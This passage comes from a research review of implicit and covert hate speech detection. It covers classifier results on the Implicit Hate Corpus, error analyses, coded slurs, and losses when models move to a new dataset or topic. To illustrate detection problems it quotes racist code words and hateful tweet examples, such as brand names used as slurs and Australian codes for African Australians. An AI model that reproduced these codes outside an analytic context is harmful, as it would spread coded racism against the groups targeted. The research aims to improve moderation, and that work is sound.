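| Probability p | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Loss L | 1.31 | 1.00 |

The same error signal passes back through the twelve layers and adjusts the encoder too, so fine-tuning changes how the network represents the post. Real steps are much smaller. *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* uses a learning rate of 0.00002, averages the loss over batches of eight posts, and uses the AdamW optimiser, which adapts the step for each weight. One pass through about 12,000 training posts therefore makes about 1,500 updates.

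An update also changes the model's scores for other posts. Suppose a harmless post about white people has the vector (1.0, 0, 1.5), which is close to the example's vector. The update above raises its probability of hate from 0.37 to 0.45. Training on harmless posts about a group lowers such scores, but if the dataset contains too few of them, the model learns to treat the group's name as a sign of hate.

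Harmless posts usually outnumber hateful ones, so an unweighted loss favours the harmless label. Proskurina and colleagues compensated by weighting the loss by class. If 35% of the posts are hateful and the weights are inversely proportional to class size, an error on a hateful post counts about 1.9 times (65/35) as much as an error on a harmless one.

### The first results on the Implicit Hate Corpus

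ElSherief and colleagues tested this kind of model on separating implicit hate from harmless posts and on sorting implicit posts into their six classes. In the six-class task, the classifier computes one score per class and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For comparison, they ran two existing moderation tools and trained support vector machines (SVMs), an older type of classifier, on word counts. The test results date from 2021 and are now mainly of historical interest.

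| Model | Binary F1 | Binary accuracy | Six-class macro F1 | Six-class accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HateSonar | 43.8 | 54.6 | | |
| Perspective | 55.2 | 63.7 | | |
| SVM, word counts | 64.4 | 72.7 | 48.4 | 54.2 |
| SVM, weighted word counts | 63.9 | 71.6 | 51.5 | 56.5 |
| BERT | 68.9 | 78.3 | 58.0 | 62.9 |
| BERT with extra paraphrases | 70.4 | 77.5 | 58.6 | 63.8 |
| The same, plus Wikidata | 69.9 | 77.3 | 54.4 | 62.8 |

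The two existing tools, HateSonar and Perspective, were nearly useless on the test posts. If about 36% of those posts are hateful, a detector that flags every post gets an F1 of 53, which is higher than HateSonar's score and almost as high as Perspective's. The comparison is unfair to HateSonar because ElSherief and colleagues had used it to remove tweets it classified as offensive.

BERT beat the word-count models by only 4.5 points of F1, even though those models ignore how words combine. Much of the "implicit" hate in the corpus must therefore be recognisable from vocabulary. This fits with the finding by Ocampo and colleagues that about half of a sample was explicit under a stricter definition.

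The extra paraphrases came from back-translation, in which software translates a post into Russian and back into English. They raised recall from 66.0% to 73.2% but lowered precision from 72.1% to 67.8%. The Wikidata version looked up names such as "Islam" or "antifa" in a public database of facts and gave the classifier an additional vector for them. This didn't help, perhaps partly because only about half of the tweets matched an entry. In 2025, Cheremetiev and colleagues similarly added background text that a language model wrote for each tweet, and BERTweet's macro F1 rose from 77.1 to 77.3. Knowledge about the people and groups in a post seems to help little if the model can't infer what the post implies about them.

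Fine-grained classification of the corpus into six classes is still hard. In 2025, Brook and Markov's best system, which also adds generated background text, had a macro F1 of 53.

### Writing out what a post implies

A label tells a moderator nothing about why a post is hateful. ElSherief and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to name the target group and write the implied statement. Each training example joined the tweet, the group and the statement into one sequence, and the model learned to predict every token from those before it:

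L = −Σ log P(token | preceding tokens)

In testing, the model received only the tweet and had to continue it. ElSherief and colleagues scored the output with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences the output shares with what annotators wrote. With the best method of choosing words, GPT-2 scored 61.3 for the target group and 58.9 for the implied statement, averaged over two annotators' versions. When only the closer version was counted, it scored 83.9 and 75.3.

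These scores are hard to interpret. Annotators wrote their statements to a fixed pattern, a group followed by what it supposedly is or does, so a wrong statement can score well by sharing many words with the right one. ElSherief and colleagues also point out that a good paraphrase in different words scores badly. For the tweet about Black people thriving in white countries, GPT-2 wrote "black people are inferior", which is a fair reading.

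GPT-2 did worse on a tweet warning that white people would soon be a majority nowhere. It named whites as the target and generated the statement that they had been driven out of the country, while the annotator wrote that minorities want to take over the world. ElSherief and colleagues treat such an answer as a complement to the annotator's, but it would point a moderator to the wrong group. The model was also trained only on hateful posts, so it never learned that a post might imply nothing hateful.

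### What the classifier missed

To understand the binary classifier's failures, ElSherief and colleagues read 100 hateful posts that their best version, BERT with extra paraphrases, had labelled harmless.

| Difficulty | Share of missed posts | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misinformation and entity framing | 25% | "three Muslims convicted" |
| Discourse relations | 19% | "I like him and he's white" |
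| Colloquial or idiomatic speech | 17% | "infrastructure is the white man's game" |
| Coded symbols | 15% | #WPWW |
| Irony | 15% | "hey kids, wanna replace white people" |
| Common sense | 11% | "POC need us and not the other way around" |
| Metaphor | 7% | a "mongrel future" |

The shares add up to 109% because some posts have more than one difficulty. Entity framing means presenting a person or group in a slanted light, which can include praise, as in a missed post that called a Nazi soldier "super cool". A discourse relation is a link between parts of a sentence. In "I like him and he's white", the "and" suggests "because", but a model that weighs mostly the words themselves will miss this. The common-sense example relies on the idea that people who need help are inferior to those who give it.

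Better language understanding would help with most of these, but probably not with "three Muslims convicted", a headline that a newspaper could also print. It becomes hateful when an account repeatedly posts such headlines about Muslims, but the classifier's input includes nothing about the account.

The classifier missed 36.3% of incitement, 29.6% of white grievance and 23.3% of stereotypes, but only 12.3% of inferiority language, 9.3% of irony and 5.5% of threats. ElSherief and colleagues had enlarged the last three classes with tweets their earlier classifier picked out, which they acknowledge may be easier to classify, and with posts from other datasets. The imported posts may be easier still because all the harmless posts came from the hate groups' tweets, so a post that reads like a Reddit joke was almost certainly hateful. The low miss rate for irony, which has a reputation for being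 difficult, is therefore weak evidence of how well the classifier would detect irony elsewhere.

The classifier often raised false alarms because a post contained the name of a group, such as "Jew" or "Black", and it associated any discussion of diversity with white grievance. Larger models haven't fixed this. Cheremetiev and colleagues fine-tuned NV-Embed, an encoder with 7 billion parameters (BERT has about 110 million), on the corpus and found that it still tended to flag harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people.

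### Explicit, implicit and subtle hate compared

ISHate, a dataset by Ocampo and colleagues, contains both explicit and implicit hate, so researchers can use it to measure how much harder implicit hate is to detect. The Implicit Hate Corpus has too few explicit posts for this comparison. Ocampo and colleagues trained several models to classify ISHate's messages as harmless, explicit hate or implicit hate. The models included HateBERT, which is BERT with further pretraining on more than a million posts from banned Reddit communities, and DeBERTa, an encoder released after BERT.

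| Model | F1, harmless | F1, explicit | F1, implicit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.382 |
| HateBERT | 0.897 | 0.829 | 0.412 |
| DeBERTa | 0.913 | 0.851 | 0.442 |
| HateBERT with added examples | 0.899 | 0.827 | 0.529 |

Even DeBERTa correctly identified only 42% of the implicit messages in the test set (78 of 186), compared with 88% of the explicit ones. HateBERT's further pretraining on hateful text made little difference. In 2026, *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* also found no benefit within the Implicit Hate Corpus, where HateBERT scored 76.5 and plain BERT 77.7.

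The gap exaggerates the difficulty of implicit hate in two ways. First, an implicit message that the model calls explicit counts as an error, although flagging it would still help a moderator. When Ocampo and colleagues rescored the best model only on separating each kind of hate from harmless messages, F1 was 0.67 for implicit hate and 0.85 for explicit hate. Second, the training set has 7,007 explicit messages and only 866 implicit ones. Adding 748 back-translated messages raised BERT's F1 on implicit hate from 0.382 to 0.523. The best score in the table, 0.529, required nearly 24,000 added messages from several methods. Scarcity therefore explains part of the gap, but rewording the same few hundred examples soon adds little.

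Ocampo and colleagues also labelled hate as subtle or not. Subtle hate makes its point in a roundabout way, for instance through a polite introduction or an unusual word order, and it can be explicit. "I'm either in North Florida or Nigeria sometimes I can't tell the difference" is implicit but not subtle, because the sentence hides its meaning without softening it. DeBERTa and BERT almost completely failed to detect subtle hate. DeBERTa's F1 was 0.128, and BERT found 4 of the 39 subtle messages in the test set. An SVM trained with back-translated examples found 17. But the models had only 182 subtle messages to learn from and 39 to be tested on, so these results can't show whether subtle hate is inherently hard to detect or just too rare in the data.

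### One word, two vectors

Code words need separate treatment, since a detector has to tell a coded use from an ordinary one. In 2016 internet trolls began replacing slurs with brand names, such as "Google" for Black people and "Skittles" for Muslims.

Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Coded Hate Speech Detection via Contextual Information*, treat this as a case of one word with two meanings. Their system, CODE, starts with ELMo, a 2018 language model that computes a word's vector from the sentence around it. "Google" therefore gets one vector in a tweet about searching the web and another in a tweet that uses it as a slur. CODE averages the vectors of all the coded uses in its training data, and separately those of all the ordinary uses. It then trains a small neural network to transform the vectors so that each use ends up near its own average, or anchor. For a coded use with transformed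 vector g, the loss is:

L = max(distance(coded anchor, g) − distance(ordinary anchor, g) + α, 0)

The margin α sets how much closer a use must be to the correct anchor than to the other one. With α = 1, a coded use that is 3 units from the coded anchor and 2 from the ordinary one has a loss of 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. If training moves it to 1.5 units from the coded anchor and 3 from the ordinary one, the loss falls to 0. Another term pulls the coded uses of all words together, on the theory that hateful contexts resemble each other regardless of the word.

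CODE then trains a second network for each known code word, with anchors for that word alone. To classify a new tweet, it checks which anchor is nearer. For a code word not in the training data, it uses the shared anchors.

Xu and colleagues trained CODE on four words, using 300 ordinary tweets and 20 to 50 hateful ones for each. They then tested it on "Skittles", a word left out of the training data.

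| Word | F1, ELMo vectors alone | F1, CODE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 0.658 | 0.753 |
| M&M | 0.582 | 0.670 |
| Pepe | 0.699 | 0.754 |
| Butterfly | 0.978 | 0.979 |
| Skittles (unseen) | 0.689 | 0.763 |

The result for "Skittles" suggests that hateful contexts have something in common across code words. But Xu and colleagues collected the tweets in a way that makes the test easier than real use. They found hateful tweets by searching for "Skittles" together with words like "Muslim", "refugee" and "terrorist", and ordinary ones by searching for it with words like "pack" and "eat". A model can do well by recognising these search words in the context. The hateful search would also match a tweet objecting to someone else's comparison of refugees with Skittles.

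The result for "Google" is based on only 49 hateful test tweets. "Pepe" stands for the alt-right, a far-right political movement, so attacks on the movement aren't hate speech under most definitions.

CODE can also classify a particular use of "Skittles" as coded or not only after someone suspects that the word is a code. BERT's vectors depend on context, as ELMo's do, but the classifier that ElSherief and colleagues built on BERT still missed posts with coded symbols. A contextual vector separates two uses of a word only if the surrounding words differ, and a short tweet with a hashtag may contain hardly any other words.

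### The best scores now

*AmpleHate* (Lee, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) reports the best score for a model trained and tested on the Implicit Hate Corpus alone, a macro F1 of 81.9, compared with 77.7 for plain BERT in the same study. ElSherief and colleagues' published figures from 2021 imply a macro F1 of about 76 for their BERT model, so the best score has risen by about six points since then. The comparison is rough because studies use different versions of the corpus.

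AmpleHate adds a step to BERT. A separate tool finds the names of groups, organisations, places and events in the post. The system then computes attention between these names and the opening marker's vector, and adds the result to that vector before classification. This is meant to make the model base its decision on how the post treats its targets. But the formula as printed takes a weighted average of copies of the opening marker's vector, which is the same vector, so adding the result would only make that vector longer. Either the code differs from the formula, or the gain comes from something else.

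When Lee, Hahn and colleagues trained on seven datasets at once, AmpleHate's score on the Implicit Hate Corpus rose to 86.1, while BERT reached 78.5. This is no longer a purely in-dataset result, and one of the seven datasets, the Social Bias Inference Corpus, may share posts with the test data.

Cheremetiev and colleagues scored 81.7, almost the same as AmpleHate, by fine-tuning Jasper, a general-purpose text encoder built from large language models. The 0.3 difference is smaller than the variation between Jasper's training runs. Jasper found 74% of the hateful posts, and 74% of the posts it flagged were hateful.

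Using a larger model doesn't by itself solve the problem. In *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation*, Nge, Su and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 20 billion parameters on several datasets. Their largest, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, was 75.7% accurate on the Implicit Hate Corpus and 91.9% accurate on a collection of posts from Gab and Reddit. They count 34,183 tweets in the corpus, far more than other studies do, so the 75.7% isn't comparable with the scores above. But the corpus was the hardest dataset in their study for every model.

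Some of the remaining errors are probably in the labels. Cheremetiev and colleagues looked at posts that their models got wrong with high confidence. Some tweets labelled harmless were hard even for people to classify, including one about "brainwashing" white people into accepting their destruction. NV-Embed classified some tweets labelled harmless as hate, and the researchers judged some of these to be obviously hateful, which means that correct predictions were counted as errors.

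## How much accuracy is lost on a new dataset or topic?

A fine-tuned detector usually loses between 10 and 30 points of macro F1 (out of 100) when tested on a dataset it wasn't trained on. In bad cases it does no better than a detector that never flags anything. It's less clear how much of this loss comes from a change of topic, because few experiments change only the topic.

The size of the loss also depends on which scores are compared. In *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability*, plain BERT fine-tuned on the Implicit Hate Corpus scores 77.7 on held-out posts from that corpus and 56.9 on the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a loss of 20.8 points. The second corpus is easier, and BERT scores 83.7 on it when trained on it, so someone who needs a detector for those posts loses 26.8 points by training on the Implicit Hate Corpus instead. In the opposite direction,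 the loss is 24.0 points when the same model is compared across the two corpora, and 18.0 when the two models are compared on the Implicit Hate Corpus.

The second method is usually the better one. It keeps the test posts fixed, so the difference can only come from the training data.

### The same result since 2018

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, tested four types of pre-BERT classifier on four datasets: personal attacks on Wikipedia editors, a general Twitter collection (Davidson), racist and sexist tweets (Waseem), and a small set of tweets attacking refugees and Muslims.

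When models were trained and tested on the same dataset, the choice of model hardly mattered. All four scored 85 to 87 on the Wikipedia comments and 78 to 83 on Waseem, and a simple model that counts short character sequences did about as well as the neural networks. Each model was then tested, as its original developers had trained it, on the other datasets, where scores ranged from 11 to 51. The study concluded that the type of data and the labelling criteria matter more than the model's architecture.

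The four models trained on tweets scored between 11 and 23 on the Wikipedia comments, worse than a detector that never flags anything. Only about 12% of these comments are attacks, so that detector would score about 47, while one that flags every comment would score roughly 11. Part of this failure comes from the change of task, because an insult to a Wikipedia editor isn't necessarily hate speech.

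Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, repeated the exercise with BERT-type encoders and 13 datasets. They kept only English tweets, removed near-duplicates and converted all labels to "hate" or "not hate". This left 83,230 tweets, 33% of them hateful. One dataset had no "not hate" tweets, so 12 remained for separate training and testing. They fine-tuned each encoder on individual datasets, on all of them combined, and on a small balanced sample drawn from all of them.

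| Encoder | Best single dataset | Sample of the same size from all datasets | All datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 57.2 | 61.4 | 67.9 |
| RoBERTa | 60.1 | 62.8 | 69.7 |
| BERTweet | 58.3 | 68.6 | 70.1 |
| TimeLMs-21 (RoBERTa with further pretraining on tweets) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 70.7 |

The scores are macro F1 averaged over the 12 test sets. The last column doesn't measure transfer, because a model trained on all the datasets has seen posts from each one it is tested on. The gap of about ten points is better understood as the loss from training on only one dataset.

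The middle column suggests that variety helps even when the amount of data stays the same. But these samples also contain equal numbers of hateful and harmless tweets, unlike the single datasets, so balance may account for some of the gain. Antypas and Camacho-Collados also collected new tweets from 2022 as an independent test. RoBERTa scored 56.2 on them after training on all the data and 78.3 after training on the small balanced sample. This reversal is surprising, but the test has only 20 hateful tweets, so each one changes recall by five points.

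A model can score much lower on a new dataset even when it shares a topic with the training data. BERTweet scored 87 on the sexism dataset it had trained on, but only 52 on another dataset that is mostly about sexism.

The worst results came from a narrow dataset about race, made up of tweets expressing prejudice against East Asians during the COVID-19 pandemic. For each encoder, the best overall model trained on a single dataset scored only 10 to 20 on it. Nearly all the test tweets (746 of 767) are hateful, so labelling every tweet hateful would have scored 49. These scores imply that the models recognised only about 7% to 20% of the hateful tweets. When the training data included tweets from this dataset, scores rose to 49 to 68.

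### Newer and larger models

The gap persists with recent models. The table shows macro F1 for models fine-tuned on the Implicit Hate Corpus. The BERT and HateBERT results come from *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability*, and the others from Cheremetiev and colleagues.

| Model | Implicit Hate Corpus | Social Bias Inference Corpus | DynaHate | ToxiGen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
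| BERT | 77.7 | 56.9 | 53.3 | |
| HateBERT | 76.5 | 58.8 | 54.8 | |
| Llama3-8B | 78.4 | 60.1 | 54.2 | 63.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 77.8 | 64.5 | 55.2 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.0 | 64.0 | 56.7 | 71.4 |
| NV-Embed | 81.2 | 77.0 | 72.6 | 84.8 |

Hateful and harmless entries are about equally common in DynaHate, so random guessing would score about 50. Most of these models do only slightly better. Llama3-8B has about 70 times as many parameters as BERT but scores one point higher on DynaHate and three points higher on the Social Bias Inference Corpus.

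NV-Embed is the exception, losing 10 points on the Social Bias Inference Corpus, 18 on DynaHate and 2 on ToxiGen compared with NV-Embed models trained on each target dataset. It scores higher on ToxiGen than on its own training corpus, so the first method would show no loss there. Size can't be the reason, because Llama3-8B is slightly larger. Cheremetiev and colleagues checked whether NV-Embed might have been trained on the test data, and found no mention of these datasets in its training details. That makes contamination less likely but doesn't rule it out, since all four datasets are public.

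Part of a large drop can also come from the score itself. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* reports that the score of a multilingual version of BERT fell from 79.5 to 43.1 between two English datasets. Changing the language lowered the score by a further 6.5 points for French and 17.7 for Arabic. The paper attributes the whole 36.4-point English drop to differences between the datasets, mainly in their annotation standards.

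But 88% of the posts in the second dataset are offensive, against about a third in the first, and macro F1 depends on that share. On the first dataset, the model found 68% of the offensive posts, and its published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 10% of the others. With the same two rates, it would have a macro F1 of only about 61 on the second dataset. So the higher share of offensive posts could by itself explain roughly half of the drop.

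Detectors that people can download and use as they are also vary widely from one test to another. *PersonaHate* gives the following F1 scores for Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, and three smaller detectors:

| Detector | Lowest of four benchmarks | Highest of four benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detoxify | 63.5 | 75.4 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 66.7 | 82.3 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 68.8 | 90.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 55.5 | 85.3 |

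Cardiff-RoBERTa's score of 90.8 on Davidson may not measure transfer, because the model may have been trained on that dataset. Its name suggests that it comes from the group in Cardiff where Antypas and Camacho-Collados work, and their pooled training data included Davidson. Llama Guard 3's F1 also varies within a single benchmark, from 92.8 on texts about Christians to 63.5 on texts about straight people.

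### From broad datasets to racism

Bourgeade and colleagues tested whether broad training data prepares a model for a narrow topic. From two broad datasets of tweets, Davidson and Founta, they kept only the hateful and normal tweets, dropping those that were merely offensive or abusive. This left 5,590 tweets in Davidson (26% hateful) and 57,355 in Founta (7% hateful).

Four of the six narrow datasets are about sexism or hatred of women: Evalita, IberEval, the women's half of HatEval and the sexism half of Waseem. The other two, the immigrants' half of HatEval and the racism half of Waseem, are about race. Both halves of Waseem use the same harmless tweets because the dataset has only one set of them.

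They fine-tuned RoBERTa, HateBERT, T5, fBERT and ToxDectRoBERTa on each dataset. T5 generates its answer as a word, "hateful" or "normal". fBERT is BERT with further pretraining on offensive posts, and ToxDectRoBERTa is a larger RoBERTa that other researchers had already fine-tuned on Founta. The table shows macro F1 on the racism half of Waseem after training on different datasets.

| Model | Waseem racism | Founta | Davidson | Founta and Davidson | HatEval immigrants |
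| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5 | 87.03 | 72.73 | 56.66 | 73.69 | 66.64 |
| RoBERTa | 86.27 | 75.52 | 56.89 | 70.72 | 70.09 |
| ToxDectRoBERTa | 86.29 | 73.47 | 69.92 | 73.45 | 73.59 |
| fBERT | 87.53 | 72.33 | 70.16 | 70.01 | 74.03 |
| HateBERT | 86.37 | 72.81 | 63.01 | 73.28 | 71.60 |

Training on Founta instead of Waseem's own tweets lowers the score by 11 to 15 points, and training on Davidson lowers it by 16 to 30. Only about 15% of the tweets in this half of Waseem are racist, so a model that never flagged anything would score about 46. RoBERTa trained on Davidson scores only 11 points above that. ToxDectRoBERTa does better with Davidson, probably in part because its earlier training included Founta.

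So calling a dataset "broad" is too coarse to predict how much accuracy is lost. Founta has ten times as many training tweets as Davidson, so this experiment can't separate the effect of quantity from that of content. Combining the two datasets changes the results little compared with Founta alone, which is unsurprising because Founta supplies 91% of the combined training data.

The last column is more useful for choosing between broad and narrow data. Models trained on HatEval immigrants, a narrow dataset on a related topic, do about as well on Waseem as models trained on Founta. Founta is better for three of the five models and HatEval for the other two, by up to six points either way. HatEval has only 4,500 training tweets, compared with Founta's 44,000. A narrow dataset can therefore be an efficient substitute, but models trained on HatEval still lose 12 to 20 points.

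Training on broad datasets transfers less well to sexism. On the sexism half of Waseem, RoBERTa scores 87.11 after training on that data and about 51 after training on Founta, Davidson or both. A classifier that never flags anything would score about 44.

Scores also drop sharply when models trained on narrow data are tested on broad data. Models trained on both race datasets score 54 to 61 on Founta, compared with 79 to 86 for models trained on Founta itself. The smallest losses are between the two broad datasets, Founta and Davidson. Models trained on Founta score 7 to 11 points lower on Davidson than models trained on Davidson, and models trained on Davidson score 5 to 8 points lower on Founta than models trained on Founta.

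### When broad data wins

On HatEval's tweets about immigrants, the five models score higher after training on broad datasets than after training on HatEval's own tweets on the topic. They score 57 to 69 after training on Founta and 44 to 52 after training on Davidson, compared with only 38 to 42 after training on the HatEval tweets.

Bourgeade and colleagues think the cause is a large difference between HatEval's training tweets and its test tweets. Their other results support this. If the test tweets contain the usual 40% of hate, a detector that never flags anything would score about 37, so the models trained on HatEval learned almost nothing useful for its own test. Yet the same models score 67 to 74 on Waseem, so they evidently learned something about racism from the training tweets, and the test tweets differ from those in a way that affects the scores. The result is therefore weak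 evidence for broad training in general, but it does show that a dataset's own training set isn't always the best one for its test.

Mixtures of narrow datasets seem to work very well for sexism, but overlap between training and test data may explain some of the gain. RoBERTa's score on Evalita rises from 69.58 with Evalita's own training data to 86.33 with all four sexism datasets. Most of HatEval's tweets about women come from the same collections as Evalita and IberEval, so HatEval's training set may include some of Evalita's test tweets. Training on only the half of HatEval about women gives RoBERTa 86.77 on Evalita, 17 points more than Evalita's own training data, which is hard to explain without such overlap. For race, where there is no obvious overlap, combining datasets made little difference. Models trained on both race datasets scored 86 to 87 on Waseem, the same as with Waseem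 alone.

### Which implicit posts the models recognise

None of these eight datasets focuses on implicit hate, so Bourgeade and colleagues ran their T5 models on the implicit posts from the Implicit Hate Corpus that they had grouped by target. The table gives the percentage of these posts that each model recognised for three target groups.

| Training data | Muslims | Black people | Immigrants or refugees |
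| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founta | 81.90 | 78.58 | 47.40 |
| Davidson | 35.58 | 78.43 | 24.82 |
| HatEval immigrants | 70.04 | 52.41 | 66.52 |
| Waseem racism | 39.95 | 2.44 | 1.30 |
| Both race datasets | 63.17 | 34.94 | 53.03 |
| Four sexism datasets | 1.13 | 2.80 | 2.45 |
| All eight datasets | 52.06 | 50.75 | 50.36 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 94.51 | 88.79 | 96.90 |

The Waseem row shows that a dataset's name can be misleading. A model trained on its "racism" half recognises 39.95% of the posts about Muslims but only 2.44% of those about Black people, no better than a model trained on sexism. Bourgeade and colleagues conclude that the data cover hatred of Muslims almost exclusively. The same model scores 87 on Waseem's own test, and a user could not tell from that score that it misses anti-Black racism.

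Training on HatEval immigrants gives much wider coverage, but adding Waseem lowers coverage for all three groups. For Muslims and Black people, training on all eight datasets also gives worse coverage than training on Founta alone, so more data didn't mean better coverage here.

The high figures need more caution than the low ones. Every post in this test is hateful, so the percentages measure only recall, and a model that flagged everything would score 100%. The Founta model's 78.58% for Black people could mean that it recognizes the insinuations, or that it flags most tweets that mention Black people, whatever they say. Running the models on the corpus's harmless tweets would have shown which. A low figure such as 2.44% doesn't have this ambiguity, because excessive flagging would raise recall.

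The bottom row probably overstates how much training on the right data helps, because Bourgeade and colleagues tested on all the implicit posts, apparently including those the last model had trained on. On held-out posts, the best recall among ElSherief and colleagues' BERT models was about 73%.

Preferring recall can be reasonable. *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) also tests models trained on general datasets, including Waseem, Davidson and Founta, on implicit hate. It treats recall as more meaningful than F1 because the test sets put explicit hate in the negative class, so correctly flagging a slur would count as a false alarm. This justifies ignoring some false alarms, but a moderator would still need to know how often the model flags harmless posts.

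### Changing the topic alone

In most of these experiments, the annotators, the guidelines and the way of finding posts change along with the topic. Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz (2022), in *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer*, designed their data to avoid this. They collected 200,000 tweets from 2020 and 2021, with 20,000 in English and 20,000 in Turkish on each of five topics (religion, gender, race, politics and sports). Twenty students labelled the tweets under one set of guidelines, with five judging each tweet as hate, offensive or normal.

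They then fine-tuned BERT, or its Turkish counterpart BERTurk, on one topic and tested it on another. To measure the loss, they divided the result by what a model trained on the target topic achieves:

recovery = score(trained on S, tested on T) / score(trained on T, tested on T)

This ratio expresses the second of the two comparisons described at the start. On average, a model recovered 96% of the target score in English and 92% in Turkish. The table shows the figures for race.

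| Trained on | Recovery on race, English | Recovery on race, Turkish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Religion | 96% | 96% |
| Gender | 98% | 95% |
| Politics | 95% | 92% |
| Sports | 93% | 91% |

The hardest topic to recover was gender in English, at 91%, and politics in Turkish, at 90%. Models trained on sports transferred worst in both languages, possibly because sports fans have their own slang.

These losses are smaller than those Bourgeade and colleagues found. By the same calculation, RoBERTa recovers 88% on Waseem racism after training on Founta and 66% after training on Davidson. Taken at face value, these results suggest that changing the topic causes little loss as long as the labelling scheme stays the same, and that most of the loss between datasets has a cause other than topic.

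The two studies use different scores. Toraman and colleagues report weighted F1, which averages the F1 of each class in proportion to its size. Only 8% of the English tweets about race are hate, while 73% are normal. A baseline that called every tweet normal would have a weighted F1 of about 62, which is 75% of the 82.3 scored by a model trained on race. If F1 for the hate class fell by 30 points, the weighted score would drop by little more than two. Measured as improvement over this baseline, training on other topics recovers a little over four fifths of what training on race provides.

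Another result in the same study suggests that the measured loss depends on the choice of score. Toraman and colleagues also tested a BERT model that other researchers had fine-tuned on HateXplain, a separate dataset with the same three classes. Without any adaptation, it had a weighted F1 of 76.9 on the English tweets, against 81.6 for BERT trained on them. That is a recovery of 94%, close to the average for a change of topic, so even a change of dataset appears to lose little accuracy by this measure.

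The Turkish data are the better test because half of the tweets about race are normal and a quarter are hate. Calling everything normal would score only 33, while a model trained on the topic scores 77.9. Training on other topics recovers almost nine tenths of that difference. Even measured against this baseline, the loss is smaller than RoBERTa's on Waseem racism after training on Founta, which recovers about 73% of the improvement over never flagging anything.

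In their appendix, Bourgeade and colleagues report another test that changes little besides the topic, and they got the opposite result. The two halves of the Waseem dataset share the same guidelines and harmless tweets, and differ only in their hateful tweets. Models trained on the sexism half score 46 to 48 on the racism half, about the same as a model that never flags a tweet. Models trained on the racism half do just as badly on the sexism half.

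| | Toraman and colleagues | Waseem's two halves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the model learns to find | Hate or offence of any kind | Sexism only, or racism only |
| How topics differ | Search words | Kind of hatred |
| Result on a new topic | Small loss | Almost complete failure |

The labels may explain the difference. A model trained on the sexism half of Waseem's dataset is taught to flag only sexism, whereas Toraman and colleagues' annotators looked for the same kind of behaviour in every topic. Their topics also overlap more, because search words define them. A tweet found through the name of a football club can contain a racist insult and still count as sports, so a model trained on "sports" may have seen some racism. The data suggest that models transfer well between topics when the labels describe hostility in general, but don't show that a model can recognise a kind of hatred it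 wasn't trained on.

They are also weak evidence about implicit hate. Toraman and colleagues labelled a tweet "hate" only if it targeted, threatened, incited violence against or called for physical harm to people because of some trait. They labelled tweets that humiliate, discriminate or insult as "offensive", along with ordinary abuse of referees and politicians. Much of what transfers between their topics is probably swearing and open threats. One Turkish tweet labelled as hate calls Jews a people of murder and Arabs a people of treason. It contains no swearing or threats, and all four models they checked, including BERTurk, classified it as normal.

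## What happens when the subject is racism in one country?

Models trained on text from the country itself can find much of its covert racism. In Ecuador, one such model reached an F1 of 0.805 on covert racism against indigenous people. The evidence on models trained on broad data is more limited and discouraging. A detector trained on American posts was almost useless on ordinary Nigerian tweets, and another flagged harmless words in New Zealand. Both tests cover hate speech in general, much of it explicit. We found no test of the harder case, in which researchers train a model on the Implicit Hate Corpus or a similar dataset and apply it to covert racism in a named country.

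### What social scientists mean by covert racism

Covert racism is racism expressed in sanitised or seemingly race-neutral terms. In *Racial Code Words*, Pfeiffer and Hu (2023) write that expressions of racial prejudice have become more covert in the United States since the civil rights era, and they study the code words people use in talk that appears "color-blind". The usual explanation is that open racism now brings social punishment in many places, so people choose words they can defend.

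The political scientists Dávila Gordillo, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2024), in *Machines Do See Color*, treat racism as a system of domination rather than one person's prejudice. Their concept is broader than implicit hate speech in that the speaker need not be hostile. A sympathetic remark that treats indigenous people as children counts as covert racism because it still presents them as inferior.

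Several habits of speech recur across countries, according to earlier research. Speakers repeat stereotypes in cleaned-up words, such as calling Asian Americans "nerds", or use code words. They also begin with a disclaimer ("I am not a racist"), present an insult as a joke, or deny that race plays any part in what someone has experienced. The stereotypes and code words differ by country, so an outsider may recognise the habit in general but still miss the racism in a given sentence.

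Racist codes can be local. The Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Coded Racism Online* documents the use of "licorice stick" for African Australians, particularly South Sudanese Australians, in Facebook comments on crime stories from the Melbourne area. One user wrote "Licorice sticks again?", and another wrote "Licorice sticks for sure" under a story that gave no hint of the suspects' race. The comment "Usual Allsorts????" refers to a kind of licorice sweet and makes sense only to readers who know the first code.

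"Tall & skinny again?" contains no code word. To interpret it, a model would need the news story above the comment and the background information that some Australians associate South Sudanese people with crime. The briefing presents chosen examples without counting such comments or testing a detector, so it can't show how common they are. But the Online Hate Prevention Institute reports that platforms often left them up even after users complained. A model could hardly have learned these codes from tweets that American hate groups posted between 2015 and 2017.

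### Five local forms in Ecuador

Dávila Gordillo and colleagues designed their study around this kind of local knowledge. A journal version, *Machines Do See Color*, appeared in *Sociological Methods & Research* in February 2026.

Under Ecuador's hacienda system, which dates from the late 16th century, indigenous people paid tribute to landowners in return for the use of a plot of land. The system disappeared only after the land reform of the 1960s. Indigenous organisations have since led national uprisings and founded a political party, despite constant resistance from the white and mestizo (mixed-descent) population. Researchers have described many mestizos as playing down discrimination while taking part in it.

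Dávila Gordillo and colleagues derived five forms of covert racism from the literature on racism in Ecuador. The examples are translated tweets from their data.

| Form | What the speaker does | Example |
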